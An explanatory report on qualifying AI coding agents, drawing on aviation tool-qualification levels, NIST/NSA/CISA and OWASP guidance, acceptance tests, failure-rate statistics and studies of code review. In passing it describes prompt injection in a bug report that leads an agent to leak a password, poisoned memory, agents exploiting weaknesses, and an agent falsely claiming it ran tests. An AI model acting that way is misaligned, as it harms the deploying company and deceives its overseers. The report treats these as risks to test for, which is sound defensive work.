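DO-330 is the aviation standard for tool qualification. A manufacturer has to apply it when it relies on a tool's output without fully checking that output by hand, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains. The tool qualification level, or TQL, depends on what the tool does and on how bad a failure of the aircraft's software would be. Level A software could cause a catastrophe if it failed, while a failure at Level D would have minor effects. TQL-1 is the strictest:

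| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces code that goes into the aircraft | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Automates a check and lets the team skip other work as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Automates a check only | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A coding agent would need TQL-1 if it wrote Level A code that nobody then verified. The requirements for developing a TQL-1 tool are about as strict as those for Level A flight software, and include written requirements and evidence that the tool meets each one. Nobody can trace a language model's weights to requirements, so a coding agent built on one seems unable to meet TQL-1.

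The table also suggests checking the agent's code with a static analyser instead. In its usual role, an analyser needs only TQL-5, and it gives the same results each time it runs on the same file. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) used one to check C++ from several models against MISRA C++, a set of coding guidelines for critical systems. An analyser can't recognise a misunderstood requirement, so people still have to check that the code does what was intended.

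### Why assurance moves to the output

Both standards are written for tools that stay the same long enough to be qualified. On four days between September 14 and 22, 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code loads or limits instruction text. Agents also vary between runs when nothing has changed, as Huang and colleagues' benchmark showed. Unlike a conventional code generator, an agent that passes a test today may fail it tomorrow.

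Checks on the output age more slowly. Let q be the share of the agent's changes that contain a serious error, and d the share of those errors that the checks catch. The share of changes with an error that gets through is then:

q × (1 − d)

If 2% of the agent's changes contain a serious error (q) and the checks catch 95% of those (d), one change in 1,000 gets through with a serious error. If an update doubles q to 4%, two in 1,000 get through. The update makes earlier evidence about q out of date, but the tests and analysers behind d are the same.

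But d, the share of errors that the checks catch, can fall too if the new version makes different mistakes. A team can measure d by planting known errors in code and counting how many the checks find. Even if the checks find all 60 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be about 5%, and planted errors may be easier to find than an agent's own.

### Guidance for ordinary software

Online retailers have no equivalent of ISO 26262, but they have a growing body of guidance, most of it from NIST, the US standards agency.

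The most established framework is NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*. Its practices fall into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. NIST doesn't intend it as a checklist. Version 1.1, which NIST's page still listed as final in April 2026, dates from 2022, before coding agents were in common use, and contains nothing specific to them. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft update that adds two practices, on continual improvement and on reliable updates.

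The framework also has an AI profile, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The title could mislead a buyer, because the additions are aimed at companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI. An organisation that only uses a coding agent will find little in them about instruction files.

Another NIST project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, should fit better when it is finished. (An executive order of September 29, 2026 requires US agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) It will adapt the agency's catalogue of security controls to five kinds of AI use, including single agents, a category that covers coding assistants according to DHInsights. By October 20, however, NIST had listed an outline only for predictive AI and no draft for agents.

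*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on October 16, 2026 by NIST, NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), gives the most concrete advice on agents so far. The three agencies ask organisations to give agents instructions that clearly identify the task's scope and limits, to allow only the access the task needs, and to route network traffic through a monitored gateway. They also advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. According to The Vanguard USA, operators should confirm that logging and the other safeguards work before restarting an agent after an incident.

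These practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies write that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The definition of an incident covers only "uninstructed" actions, and the agencies count an action that results from prompt injection as instructed. If a prompt injection in an outsider's bug report caused the shop's agent to leak a password, the leak would be an ordinary security incident, and the shop would need its own plan for it.

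OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It is a list of risks rather than a procedure. The first risk is "agent goal hijack", which includes prompt injection. The list also covers misused tools, excessive privileges, poisoned memory and compromised add-ons. It is probably the best starting list of attacks for the shop to test.

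| Guidance | Instructions | Permissions | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework, version 1.1 | Nothing specific to agents | Least privilege for people and tools that can reach the code | Suggests an audit trail from development tools |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | State the scope and limits of the task | Only the access the task needs; a strict list of network addresses | Collect and keep evidence; check that monitoring works |
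| OWASP's list | Expect outside text to redirect the agent | No more autonomy than the task needs | Record what agents do |

None of this binds a private company by itself. A customer can make NIST's framework binding by writing it into a contract, and car suppliers usually become bound by ISO 26262 in the same way. Aviation is stricter because regulators expect manufacturers to follow the DO standards or justify another method.

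An organisation that wants an acceptance test for a coding agent currently has to write its own, though more guidance is coming. NIST started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation, which could matter to the shop because the agent there acts under the engineer's account and a log may not distinguish the two. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports plans to revisit NIST's guidance on logs. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary of attacks on agents, open for comment until December 18.

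### An acceptance procedure for the shop

The following procedure applies the logic of tool qualification at a scale that a small company could manage. It is meant for a company that has chosen Claude Code and already uses managed settings to limit what the agent can do.

1. List every instruction layer. For each, record who wrote it, who may change it and which version is in use. The list should include skills, hooks, MCP servers and stored memory as well as the instruction files. Someone should compile it on an ordinary engineer's machine, because a clean test machine won't have the private CLAUDE.local.md that stops Claude Code from loading the team's AGENTS.md. If nobody knows where an item came from, the shop should remove it.
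2. Turn each important rule into a test that a program can score. For "Never commit secrets", put a fake payment key in a configuration file, assign a task that touches the file, and search every commit for the key. Run the same tasks without the rule too, to see whether it is needed.
3. Test conflicts and outdated rules. Give the agent the refund task with its two conflicting money rules, starting once from shop and once from shop/payments, and check each time that €19.99 reaches the charging function as 1999. Then name a test command that no longer exists, and plant an instruction in a bug report. The team has to decide on the right behavior before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the agent did.
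4. Fix the versions. Record the versions of the tool, the model, the settings, the instruction files and the add-ons with every result, and switch off automatic updates. The vendor may still change text that the shop can't see, as Willison found with GPT-5, so a fixed version number isn't a complete guarantee.
5. Run a pilot on low-risk work, such as an internal stock report. The agent should have no production credentials. Two engineers compare each final report with the diff, and the team agrees beforehand what would end the pilot, for instance a single claim to have run tests that never ran.
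6. Rerun the tests whenever the model, the tool's prompt or an instruction file changes. A reworded style rule may need only the tests that concern it. A new model needs all of them.

Organisations should do all of this where a failure can't hurt anyone, using fake keys and a copy of the database. NIST, NSA and CISA set a similar condition for attack tests that use AI systems.

Teams are most likely to skip the third step. It takes more imagination than the others, and the vendor's tests can't replace it because the vendor has never seen the organisation's files.

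### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the agent completes the test for secrets 300 times and never commits the key. If its true failure rate is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of that result is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

At p = 1% this is 0.049, just under 5%. A failure rate above about 1% would therefore produce 300 clean runs less than 5% of the time, so the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For n clean runs in general, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which the 3 ÷ n rule approximates:

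| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

A 1% failure rate is high for a serious harm. If 20 engineers each give the agent ten tasks a day, it means an average of two failures a day. To get the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 clean runs. Keeping the real payment key off the engineers' machines would take far less work.

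The limit also holds only for the conditions of the test. Suppose the agent always commits the key when it edits the deployment script and never does otherwise. If all 300 runs use the refund task, they will all be clean and the test will miss the fault. A better test spreads the runs over many tasks like those engineers actually assign. A new model, prompt or instruction file changes the conditions, so the count of clean runs starts again from zero.

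Running the tests is affordable. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, running GPT-5.2 on a task with an instruction file cost $0.54, so 300 runs would cost $162. Testing ten rules separately every week, with 300 runs each, would cost about $7,000 a month, but one task can often test several rules at once. Writing realistic tasks and the programs to score them costs more than running the tests.

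### Whether people can review everything

Many organisations will want to skip most of this qualification work and rely on an engineer reading every change. In ISO 26262's terms, they would be claiming TD1 based on human review. The best evidence on whether review catches enough of the agent's errors to justify that claim comes from a company that tried to double its output.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 engineers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers compared each engineer's monthly output before and after first using AI tools, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. In their main estimate, AI raised output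 to 1.46 times its earlier level at April 2026 usage. The raw figure was 2.09 times, which includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
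| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Assuming that these percentages and the volume figures start from roughly the same months, there were 310 pull requests after for every 100 before. People commented on about 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the 100, so they did more careful reviewing in total even though they commented on a smaller share. But about 99 got no human review, up from 11. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

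Measured quality didn't drop sharply. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly, and engineers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is only partly reassuring because, as He and colleagues acknowledge, such measures miss undiscovered defects, and a missing permission check can go unnoticed for years. The figures on review also come from a single company that had deliberately started to let AI approve some changes, so they show what one organisation did under pressure and don't prove that AI always has this effect.

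*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found milder results in a wider sample, the public AI repositories of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no detectable AI use, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for much of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

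AI-written changes may also take more effort to review. At He and colleagues' company, these changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The number of review rounds didn't rise, but a study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

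If review and other human work limit what a company can deliver, an increase in code should lead to a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub users. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users now use AI privately. People who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

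Demirer and colleagues describe the relation between code and later human effort with a standard production formula, and estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.25. As an illustration, give code X and human effort H equal weight in one stage of the work. Output is then:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, tripling the code raises output by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because the people at that stage limit output.

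The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, since a project may release once a month however much code it has ready. The researchers also couldn't measure quality directly, and they had little data on private company software, where most paid engineers work. Still, the two studies used very different data, and both found far more code arriving than people could handle in the old way.

### Security defects in code that works

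Human review matters because agents often seem to write insecure code, although the available evidence comes from tests of older models. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, published in December 2025, Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent SWE-agent produced working code for 61% of them, but only 10.5% of its solutions were secure. The problem remained when the requests included hints about the likely vulnerability.

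The researchers chose requests for which human programmers had originally written vulnerable code, so the rate for ordinary tasks should be lower. The model is also several generations old, and current ones may do much better. The gap between the two percentages is more relevant to an acceptance test. Besides checking that the refund arrives, the shop needs to test that the endpoint refuses a stranger who requests a refund on somebody else's order.

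### When strict qualification is worth the cost

Full qualification is most justified where a failure could injure someone. It requires a named team to write down what it relies on the agent for, and it leaves evidence that an investigator can examine later. A team that skips qualification because the agent "usually works" cannot say how often it fails.

Strict qualification can make things less safe, though, when it is applied to a coding agent as a whole. If qualification took three months and the agent was updated weekly, engineers would always be about a dozen versions behind, and some of the versions they lacked would contain security fixes. After the flaw in plugin checks was disclosed in September 2026, such a company would have had to choose between a version with a known flaw and one it hadn't qualified.

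Delay also hurts a company commercially, though less than the figures for code suggest. A company that waits gives up some of the 30% increase in releases, which is much smaller than the 180% increase in commits. But He and colleagues found that output rose by only about 12% when an engineer started using AI and kept growing for at least nine months, so starting late also postpones the larger gains.

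For most organisations, the better compromise is to qualify each use of the agent rather than the agent itself. For a stock report that only employees see, automated tests and an ordinary review are enough. The refund endpoint needs a reviewer who knows the payments code and tests that a person wrote from the requirements, including one for the stranger's request. The shop could keep the deployment script off limits to the agent until the script has tests that would catch a bad change.

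This also makes better use of the reviewers. By April 2026, people at He and colleagues' company were commenting on about a fifth of pull requests. The researchers advise organisations to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. If people at the shop can review only one change in five that closely, they should include every change to payments.
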